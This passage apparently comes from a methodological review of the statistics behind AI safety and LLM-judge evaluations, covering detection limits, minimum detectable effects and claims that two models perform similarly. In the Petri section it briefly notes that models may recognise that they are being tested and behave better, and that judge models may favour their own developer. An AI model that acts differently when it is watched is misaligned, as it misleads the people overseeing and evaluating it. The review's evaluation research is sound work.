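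False alarms make a clean result even less likely. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe system would have only a 1.8% chance of getting through 400 prompts without a flag. People must therefore check the flagged responses before the team can report zero cases. The judge's misses also raise the upper limit, which for 400 prompts goes from 0.75% to 0.87% at a sensitivity of 0.86.

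The limit also assumes independent prompts. If a suite has families of 10 similar prompts and results within a family correlate at 0.1, 400 prompts carry about as much information as 211 independent ones. With families of 25, that number falls to about 118.

One of Kaur's examples shows why the unit of analysis matters. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. Nobody can calculate the rate per response without knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

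A benchmark's detection limit applies only to prompts like the ones in it. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attacks may resemble the benchmark prompts more than ordinary queries do, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks with which to check this.

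For very rare harms, a better way of provoking the behaviour can provide far more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose a campaign by skilled testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, if each prompt provokes harm 0.1% of the time in unsafe models and 0.05% of the time in acceptable ones. The campaign success rates are Kaur's illustration, and a team would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

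### Published gains below the detectable difference

Anand checked whether the improvements in published papers are large enough for the papers' benchmarks to detect. Of the 320 papers Anand sampled, 227 compared systems using a language-model judge. Anand could convert 60 of their main improvements to a scale of 0 to 5 points, and the median of these was 0.28 points.

Seventeen of the 60 improvements were on MT-Bench, the conversation test for which Anand had estimated the error components. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below Anand's floor for detectable differences, which is 0.54 points with one judge and all 80 questions. Nine of the papers stated how many questions they had used, and their improvements were still below the floor when it was recalculated for those numbers.

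Because Anand's floor is 1.96 standard errors of the difference instead of 2.8, the corresponding MDE is higher, at 0.77 points.

Anand also calculated the floor using different systems and judges from those in the papers. The calculation used the full panel of nine with the general rubric, and MT-Bench's own instructions lowered the floor by about 8% in a matched comparison. A judge may also favour two versions of one model to a similar degree, which would make a small gain easier to detect.

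The smallest detectable difference falls the most if a paper claims only that one system scores better according to one named judge. Anand's estimates imply that it is then about 0.26 points. The median gain of 0.17 is still below that, so at least nine of the 17 gains would be too small to detect, though some of the larger ones might be detectable.

Win rates gave a similar result. The median improvement in the 53 papers that reported a win rate was 7.0 percentage points. Of the 53 improvements, 37 were below Anand's floor for a single judge, and 27 were below the floor for two judges.

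An improvement too small for a suite to detect reliably can still be real. When Anand compared two sets of answers from the same system, only 2.5% of the comparisons were significant, so the test does not produce too many false positives. But these studies had little chance of detecting gains of the size they reported.

Readers often can't check this for themselves. In automated coding of all the papers, only 19.8% stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. In a sample of 30 that a person read, 16.7% did. Both figures may be too high, because they count papers that ran each comparison twice only to swap the order of the answers. About 46% of papers reported any measure of uncertainty, and 39% identified the exact version of the judge.

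### A study that reports its own MDE

Goel and Gurevych are an exception. They tested 15 agents on AgentCIBench's 117 scenarios and found that the share of scenarios with a privacy leak ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points for these comparisons and 17.2 points for a follow-up with 50 scenarios. They decline to draw firm conclusions about individual types of leak, for which they had only 18 to 75 scenarios each.

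The paper's formula appears to leave out the second agent's error. The published figures match 2.8/√n on the scale the paper uses, but comparing two separate samples requires 2.8 × √(2/n), which raises the minimum detectable effect for the main study to about 16 points. The smaller published figure would be right if two agents' results correlated at 0.5 across scenarios. This is possible, since all the agents faced the same scenarios, but the paper specifies a test for separate samples.

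The 117 scenarios are also not fully independent, because the researchers generated them from 28 starting ideas. If results for scenarios from the same idea correlated at 0.3, the minimum detectable effect would rise from 16 to about 22 points.

Neither problem undermines the main finding, a gap of 84 points between the best and worst agents. The study can't distinguish the leak rates of Claude Opus 4.7 (13.7%) and GPT-5.4 (18.8%).

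The follow-up is weaker. Agents had to operate the applications themselves, and the leak rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 14% to 43%. Goel and Gurevych report a power of 99.7% for this comparison, which is consistent with a sample of 50 runs. But the 43% comes from only 14 runs, because most of the others ended before the agent had finished. With 14 runs, the power to detect a rise of that size is about 65%. They do warn that this sample is small and that readers should not treat the new rate as precise.

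### A claim that two models perform similarly

Finding no difference is evidence of equality only if the study could have detected a difference that matters. In January 2026, Anthropic published Petri results for a range of frontier models and concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 "perform similarly well" and had the strongest results overall. The plots show a 95% interval for each model's average score on each behaviour, but the claim of similarity depends on the interval for the difference between the two models.

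Suppose both models averaged 0.05 on some harmful behaviour, on Petri's scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the scores could then be at most √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.22. In this worst case, the 95% interval for the difference between the models would be ±0.032 if all 362 transcripts were independent, and ±0.045 if only the 181 seeds were independent. Either interval would rule out true averages of 0.02 and 0.08, but not 0.035 and 0.065, where one model would score nearly twice as high as the other. Less extreme scores or a paired analysis would narrow the interval.

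The average also doesn't show how many seeds could plausibly provoke a given behaviour, which may be only a few. Anthropic cautions that the score depends on this number. If only 20 seeds gave a model a chance to deceive a user, and both models did so half the time, the comparison would use only 40 relevant transcripts per model. The 95% interval for the difference in their deception rates would then be ±22 points, or ±31 if the second auditor's transcripts added no information.

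More seeds would not remove two other sources of error: possible favouritism by the judges and models recognizing that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 was itself one of the three judges, and another, GPT-5.1, came from the developer of GPT-5.2. Favouritism on both sides may partly cancel, but readers can't tell from the published averages how much remains. Recent Claude models also often remarked that they were being tested, though Anthropic cut such remarks by about half on Claude models by making the scenarios more realistic. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will look too good, and two models that recognize tests at different rates could get the same score while behaving differently in real use.

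To support a claim of similarity, a developer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. If two models both misbehave at a rate p, an 80% chance of confirming that they differ by less than a margin d requires

scenarios per model = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.645 comes from testing each side of the margin at the 5% level. With 1.28, each of the two tests has a 90% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is about 80%.

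At a 5% rate, confirming that two models are within 2 points of each other takes about 2,030 scenarios per model, and confirming that they are within 1 point takes about 8,100. Even with a perfect judge, HarmBench's 400 requests are enough to confirm only a margin of 4.5 points, which is almost as large as the 5% rate.
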